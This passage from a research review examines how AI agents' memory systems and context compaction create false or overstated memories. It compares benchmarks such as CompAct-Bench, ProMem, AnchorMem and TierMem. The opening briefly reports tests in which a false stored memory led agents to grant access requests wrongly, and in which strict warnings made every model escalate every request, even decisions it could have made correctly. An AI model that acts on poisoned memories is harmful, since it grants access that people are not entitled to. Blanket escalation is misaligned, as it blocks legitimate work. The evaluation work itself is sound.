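Marking doubtful memories as unverified only partly prevented these errors. Without a label, the agent granted 72% of requests based on Mem0's false memory. With the label, it granted between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In another version of the test, the label cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of wrongly granted requests from 77% to 18% but had no effect on gpt-4o-mini or Qwen 2.5 72B.

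The label also causes unnecessary escalations when the memory is right. With the label, Claude Haiku 4.5 escalated 74% of the requests that it could have decided correctly from an accurate memory. A stronger warning, which told the agent not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it, eliminated wrong grants, but only because it made every model escalate every request, including those based on correct memories. If the agent has no information besides the memory, it can't tell whether the memory is correct, and a warning doesn't change that.

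Three models received the false memory along with a staff directory that listed Alice as a viewer. They made the right decision every time, with no wrong grants or unnecessary escalations, even without a warning about the memory. Kwon sensibly recommends that no important decision rest on a single memory. However, the directory in the test was always correct and the prompt described it as authoritative, while a real directory may be out of date.

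Many personal memories can't be checked against a directory or other official record. A summary of why Ana got a dog, for example, can only be checked against what she originally wrote.

These tests are all small. The case without an attacker had four conversations and 16 decisions per product, and the directory test used 30 decisions per model. Kwon ran the models at a setting that makes their output nearly repeatable and describes the rates as exact for the constructed cases, not as estimates for real use. Identical figures across models, such as the 81%, partly reflect how many of the requests were at or below admin level. The tests can help identify what an agent reacts to, but they can't measure how often a deployed assistant grants something it shouldn't.

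### Resuming a task after compaction

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how compaction affects complete tasks. The researchers collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in three out of three attempts: 79 required searching the web, 96 required fixing software, and 25 were office tasks with files and tools. They stopped one successful attempt at each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A model then compressed the history to about 10% of its length, and the agent continued from the same point with only the summary.

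Twelve models wrote the summaries, and within each type of task the same agent continued the work, so differences in the results should come from the summaries. On average, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks. It completed the most with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (65.5%), and the fewest with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). With 200 tasks, the gap between the top two could easily be chance.

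The summaries may not have caused all of the remaining 43.3%. The agent was allowed only as many further actions as the successful attempt had needed from that point, so even with the full history, a new attempt might take a different route and run out of actions. The compression was also harsher than an agent would normally need. After a quarter of the task, the software histories averaged only 2,300 tokens, which no current agent would have to compact, and the summaries had to fit in about 230.

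The effect depended on the type of task and on when the compaction happened. The last column gives the results when the agent continued with all the code changes it had already made, but without the history or a summary.

| Compaction after | Web search | Software | Software, no history or summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the task | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

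A coding agent can look at the code to see what it has done, so a poor summary does limited damage. After a quarter of the task, the summaries didn't help at all. A web-search agent's findings are recorded only in its history, so it depends more on the summary the further it gets, and its success rate falls. Conversations are like the web searches, since only the transcript records what Ana and Ben told each other.

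Chen and colleagues also found two main patterns in the failures. If the summary left out information or progress, the agent often repeated work and used up its remaining actions. If the summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent tended to stop too early. For example, an agent trying to identify the author of an anonymous pamphlet might find one letter that suggests a certain printer and plan to check two more archives. If the summary then names the printer as the author, the agent has no reason to check the archives and gives its answer.

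This second pattern is the same error as turning Ana's "may leave" into "left", with a clearer consequence. It is also harder to notice during a run than repeated searches, because an agent that stops early looks efficient. An instruction to separate confirmed findings from tentative ones, like the one in the SAM memory system, might prevent some of these failures. CompAct-Bench would be a good test of this, because its main experiments gave all twelve models the same prompt and the agent's success gives a score that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the summary.

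## Do verification and keeping the original text work better than instructions?

A model may invent connections even when instructed not to. Developers have also tried checking each memory entry against the conversation before storing it, and keeping the original conversation to consult when a question arrives. Keeping the original text has clearly improved answers in several experiments, while checking has had only a small measured effect on the accuracy of stored memories. These results provide little evidence about false links, because the researchers mostly measured correct answers and missing details.

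### Checking entries before storing them

*Beyond Static Summarization* describes ProMem, a system that checks and repairs its own memory entries. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini drafts a list of entries from a whole session. Meanwhile a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, extracts details such as times and places, groups the messages by topic, writes down the main events and proposes relations between them (one event caused another, or came before it).
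2. ProMem compares the embedding of each event with those of the draft entries. If no entry has a similarity above 0.6, the draft has probably missed the event, and ProMem adds it.
3. ProMem matches each entry to the most relevant message and runs an entailment check. It keeps an entry that the message supports. It splits any other entry into single facts and checks each fact against the same message. If a fact fails, a language model corrects or discards it.
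4. For each proposed relation, a model writes a test question, such as why the user chose to learn a certain programming tool. If the stored entries already answer the question, ProMem drops the relation as redundant. If they don't, it checks the relation against the dialogue and stores it only if the dialogue supports it.

Splitting an entry lets ProMem keep the parts that are true. "Ana adopted a dog to cope" should fail the check against Ana's message about the dog. ProMem would then keep "Ana adopted a dog" and, if the correcting model follows its instructions, discard the motive. StructMem has no comparable step, so it stores whatever its model writes.

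### Can one message confirm a link between two?

Checking entries against a single message works especially badly for links, because a link often depends on two messages. Suppose Ana wrote on 3 May, "If I leave the bakery, I'll get a dog", and on 20 June, "I've left, and I did what I said I'd do." Only the two messages together support the entry "Ana left the bakery and got a dog, as she had planned", because the first just states a condition and the second doesn't mention a dog.

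Splitting the entry doesn't help, because ProMem checks all the resulting facts against the same message. If it picked the May message, "Ana left the bakery" would fail the check. The correcting model also receives only that message, with an instruction to discard any inference the message doesn't support. ProMem could therefore lose both a true link and a true fact.

ProMem's check on relations is broader because it compares them with the whole dialogue, so in principle it can confirm a link between two messages. But the prompt for proposing relations allows any that are "highly probable" and strongly supported by common sense, and a circumstantial inference can meet that standard. The paper doesn't print the instruction for the later check, so it is unclear whether a guess about Ana's motive would pass. ProMem also seems to look for relations only within a session, whereas StructMem connects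 events that may be weeks apart. To check those links, ProMem would need to keep the older messages too.

With GPT-4o-mini, the relation check found 12 relations out of 472 (2.54%) that ProMem should have stored but hadn't. With Llama, it found 17. The paper does not report how many proposed relations lacked support in the dialogue, which would be the closest figure to a rate of false links.

### How much did the checks improve the memories?

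The researchers tested ProMem mainly on HaluMem, the benchmark that compares stored memories with a reference list.

| System | Recall | Accuracy of memories | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMem | 81.37% | 94.68% | 63.43% |
| MemOS | 84.81% | 86.25% | 67.23% |
| LightMem | 57.94% | 92.33% | 55.81% |
| Mem0 | 42.91% | 86.26% | 53.02% |

The accuracy figures for Mem0 and MemOS are HaluMem's target precision. On HaluMem's stricter accuracy measure, Mem0 scored only 60.86%. If ProMem's 94.68% is also target precision, the comparison is fair but narrow, because target precision leaves out memories about subjects not on the reference list. ProMem's figure also can't be compared with MemGuard's 89.5%, which is for the stricter measure.

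The 84.81% recall that the ProMem paper lists for MemOS appears to be a mistake. HaluMem reports 74.07%, which is consistent with the F1 score of 79.70% that the ProMem paper gives for MemOS. With the lower figure, ProMem has the best recall as well as the best accuracy.

The researchers also removed parts of ProMem one at a time.

| Version | Recall | Accuracy of memories | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
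|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ProMem | 81.37% | 94.68% | 63.43% | 17.43% |
| No entailment check | 80.84% | 93.43% | 60.35% | 21.40% |
| No search for missed events | 69.48% | 94.51% | 58.45% | 18.00% |
| No relations | 81.15% | 94.42% | 61.12% | 18.40% |
| One extraction, no checks | 54.03% | 92.64% | 50.60% | 25.13% |

ProMem's entailment check raised the accuracy of memories by only 1.25 points, while its search for missed events raised recall by 12 points. ProMem leads Mem0 by 8.4 points, but a single extraction without any checks was already 6.4 points ahead, so most of the lead must come from something else, such as the extraction prompt or the choice of models.

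The check improved the answers more than the memories, cutting hallucinated answers from 21.4% to 17.4%. It is odd that such a small improvement in the memories had this effect. The check may have removed many errors from memories on unlisted subjects. Target precision would not reflect those errors, but they could still mislead the answering model.

In a separate count, the check flagged 108 of 1,284 items (8.41%) with GPT-4o-mini and 348 of 2,199 (15.83%) with Llama. The paper calls all the flagged items hallucinations, but it reports no human review of them, and some may have been true statements supported by another message.

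The results also depend on the model that makes the corrections. When Llama 3.1 8B both extracted the memories and answered the questions, ProMem's memories were no more accurate than Mem0's (82.32% versus 82.56%), although ProMem still found more memories.

ProMem uses a modest amount of compute. It used about 11,600 tokens per session, compared with 10,000 for Mem0, and took 21 seconds and about four model calls. A system can do this work in the background after a session ends, and needs to do it only once, however many questions follow.

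### Using facts to find the original text

*AnchorMem* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conversation and uses extracted facts as an index to it. A model extracts short facts from each piece of the conversation, and the system links each fact to its piece. The system then groups similar facts from different pieces, and a model writes a short account, called an event, of each group. When a question arrives, the system finds the ten facts and ten events that best match it. It replaces the facts with the original text they came from and gives the answering model that text and the events.

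The paper illustrates the method with a user who is allergic to peanuts, once enjoyed cooking with sunflower oil, and got hives after eating satay. A system that keeps rewriting its memories wrongly advises this user to avoid oily foods. Shen and colleagues say that repeated rewriting blurs the details in generated summaries. A system based on a graph of entities makes a different error, connecting the satay to peanut oil through the general word "oil". They call such links "spurious connections".

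AnchorMem also makes a doubtful connection in the same illustration. The user says, "Yesterday I ate satay and got hives", and AnchorMem extracts the fact "Satay caused hives". That is a sensible guess, given the allergy, but the user didn't say it. The mistake does less harm than it would in StructMem, because the answering model reads the user's message instead of the extracted fact.

The events are riskier because they do reach the answering model. The prompt for writing them describes the model as a "storyteller" and asks it to fill in the why, how, where and who from the source text. This resembles StructMem's request for causes, but AnchorMem's model has the original messages when it writes an event, so it can at least check whether Ana gave a reason for getting a dog.

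On LoCoMo with gpt-4o-mini, AnchorMem answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.0% for LightMem and 39.3% for Mem0 in the same tests. Mem0's developers report 66.9% for their system when it retrieves 20 memories, and AnchorMem scored 73.8% at that setting, so its real lead over Mem0 may be about 7 points rather than 31. A plain search over the raw text scored only 47.9%, so keeping the conversation is evidently not enough if the software can't find the right part of it.

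Shen and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Accuracy was 69.5% for the full system, 65.1% without the events and 30.5% without the original text. The last figure probably exaggerates the value of the original text, because ten short facts contain much less information than the ten pieces they came from. The extraction prompt also doesn't ask for dates, and accuracy on questions about time fell to 15%. StructMem, which stores a timestamp with every entry, answers about three quarters of the LoCoMo questions without going back to the conversation.

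Building AnchorMem for the ten LoCoMo conversations took 7.5 million tokens, about four times as many as StructMem. More than two thirds of AnchorMem's tokens went to writing events.

### Going back only when the summary falls short

Reading the original text for every question is slow. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a two-level memory meant to avoid this. The lower level holds the complete conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens, and the upper level holds summaries that each link to their page. For each question, a small trained model called the router reads the best-matching summaries and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, TierMem reads the linked pages and can search for others, for up to three rounds.

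They tested it on LoCoMo and on LongMemEval, another set of questions about long chat histories.

| Evidence used | LoCoMo accuracy | Input tokens per LoCoMo question | Time per LoCoMo question | LongMemEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 s | 67.8% |
| Summaries, then pages if needed | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 s | 75.2% |
| Pages for every question | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 s | 80.8% |

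On LoCoMo, the router recovered most of the accuracy that the summaries had lost. The abstract reports a 54.1% reduction in input tokens, but this leaves out the 584 tokens that the router reads for each question. The reduction is 46% when those tokens are included.

The pointers raised TierMem's accuracy slightly, from 77.5% to 81.7%, on the questions it sent back to the original text. Without them, it had to search all the pages.

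The router usually detects when the summaries lack a needed detail. For example, when they mention that Joanna recommended a book series but don't name it, the router sends the question to the original pages. It identified 71.7% of the questions that needed the original pages. Zhu and colleagues also classified the 378 LoCoMo questions that were answered incorrectly from the summaries alone. The summaries lacked the necessary information in 41.3% of these cases and were too general in 28.8%, as when "Sweden" became "her home country". Their classification has no category for invented claims.

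False links are a different problem, and the router could make them worse. Its prompt recommends answering from the summaries if they contain a snippet that it could copy into the answer. Suppose the question is why Ana adopted a dog, and a summary says "Ana adopted a dog to cope." The invented motive is such a snippet, so the summary looks complete. If the summary had left out the motive, TierMem would probably have gone back to the conversation and found that Ana gave no reason. Training can't fully solve this, because the router has access only to the question and the summaries, and a well-written false link looks the same as a true one.

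*CliffCompaction* describes a similar effect in coding agents. It argues that when a summary is mostly correct, the model treats it as complete and doesn't reopen the files.

### Weak points in the verification

TierMem can also add facts from the original pages to its summaries. A model extracts the facts from a page and must give an exact quotation for each one. Software then looks for the quotation in the page, so the system does not rely on the model to name the right source. This ties facts to their sources more strongly than a prompt that only asks for citations.

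However, when TierMem can't find a fact's quotation, it doesn't reject the fact. It looks for a page that shares keywords with the fact and links the two. "Ana adopted a dog to cope" shares most of its words with the page about the dog, so it could appear to have a genuine source even if its quotation was invented. A second model then selects the facts worth storing. Its prompt requires facts grounded in the conversation but includes only the question and the candidate facts, so the model can judge whether a fact is relevant and specific but would have trouble judging whether it is true to the source.

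Zhu and colleagues ran the same LoCoMo questions three times, adding new facts to the summaries after each run. The number of questions answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245, while overall accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.5%. Errors therefore did not build up noticeably over the three runs. But the questions never changed, so the test doesn't show how the new facts would affect answers to other questions.

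Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, go further and write that their system structurally excludes fabrication. Its citation lock rule allows an answer to cite only material that the model has opened, and requires the cited material to support every claim. Software can enforce the first requirement by offering the model no other citations, but it can't enforce the second, because the model can still cite a real message that doesn't support its claim.

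Zhu and Wu, of the company Zero Labs, report 93.6% accuracy on LoCoMo. About 6% of that benchmark's reference answers are wrong, so it has almost no room to measure further improvement. The score also doesn't show how often a citation fails to support its claim.

### Verbatim excerpts for coding agents

The most direct comparison between generated summaries and original wording comes from coding agents. CliffCompaction shortens the history with fixed rules instead of a language model. It drops tool results longer than 500 characters, reduces tool calls to their main arguments and cuts the agent's written reasoning to 300 characters. It keeps the task description and the latest turns in full.

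These excerpts, which keep the original wording, did slightly better than generated summaries. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the open model Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of command-line tasks with the excerpts and 55.5% with summaries when its context was limited to 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens the difference was 3 points, well within the variation between runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the excerpts were ahead by 1 point with one model and 2 points with another.

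Dropping text is riskier for conversations, because an assistant can't rerun them as it can a command. CliffCompaction also discards its older excerpts, so a conversational system that copied its rules would soon lose the early messages unless it stored them elsewhere.

### How useful are the connections?

Raw text contains no false links except those the speakers make, but the answering model must work out every connection from the pieces the search finds. Xu and colleagues argue that a memory of isolated facts is not enough to answer questions about the order of events or about several events at once. They also consider knowledge graphs, the usual alternative, resource-intensive and fragile to build. StructMem's consolidation is meant to supply the connections in advance.

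Three of the systems have been tested with and without some of their connections:

| System and benchmark | Part removed | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructMem, LoCoMo | Older entries in the summaries | 75.7% | 76.8% |
| ProMem, HaluMem | Relations between events | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| AnchorMem, LoCoMo | Event summaries | 65.1% | 69.5% |

The connections helped every time, by 1 to 4.5 points. TierMem gained almost 12 points on LoCoMo by reading the original pages for every question. The systems, models and judges differ, so the comparison is only rough.

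AnchorMem's gain may not come mainly from connections. Its events produced about 69 more correct answers, including 47 to questions that need only a single fact and 21 to questions that combine several. The events probably helped partly by giving the answering model information that the search for facts had missed.

Keeping the original text doesn't always give better results either. In the ProMem paper's preliminary test on HaluMem, a search over the original conversations answered 74.1% of questions correctly, more than the finished ProMem did. But on LoCoMo, ProMem scored 77.6% and a search over raw text scored 63.6%. Retrieving more can also lower accuracy on some questions. When Shen and colleagues raised the number of retrieved facts and events from 10 to 50 each, AnchorMem's overall accuracy rose from 69.5% to 75.5%, but its accuracy on questions about time fell by almost 3 points.

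A model can invent a connection just as easily when answering a question as when summarising. If an assistant reads Ana's messages and guesses that she got the dog to cope, the guess affects one answer and can still be corrected from the messages. But if the guess is in a stored summary, it can affect every later answer on the subject. This is a good reason to store connections separately from the statements they join, with pointers to both messages. StructMem's stored entries are only a partial substitute for the messages, because a model wrote them too.

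### A comparison nobody has published

No study seems to compare instructions, verification and raw text on the same measure of false links. Xu and colleagues counted false links but compared only two prompts. ProMem measured the accuracy of entries and counted missing relations. AnchorMem and TierMem scored whether answers were correct, and both told the judge to be generous and accept an answer if it "touches on the same topic" as the reference. Such a judge could easily accept an answer that includes an invented cause.

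In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey ways to trace an agent's evidence. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets they examined evaluated the whole chain from the original evidence through memory to the final action, though they warn that their collection is not exhaustive. They also distinguish information that influenced a decision from information that supports it. A false memory can influence a decision without supporting it, so a complete record of what an agent read doesn't show that its answer was justified.

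In its present form, Xu and colleagues' link audit couldn't settle the comparison, because it checks for false links only in summaries. A system that stores only raw text has no summaries, so it would score zero false links even if its answers contained many invented causes. The comparison would have to count false links in the answers.

A test could use questions about connections the speakers didn't state, such as why Ana adopted a dog, where the right answer is that she didn't say. It would also need questions about connections they did state, or a system could do well by always declining to answer. The same model could then answer from StructMem's default summaries, from summaries that had passed a check against all the relevant messages, and from the original text, with the same number of tokens each time. LoCoMo's conversations are short enough for a person to check every answer against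 the full transcript.
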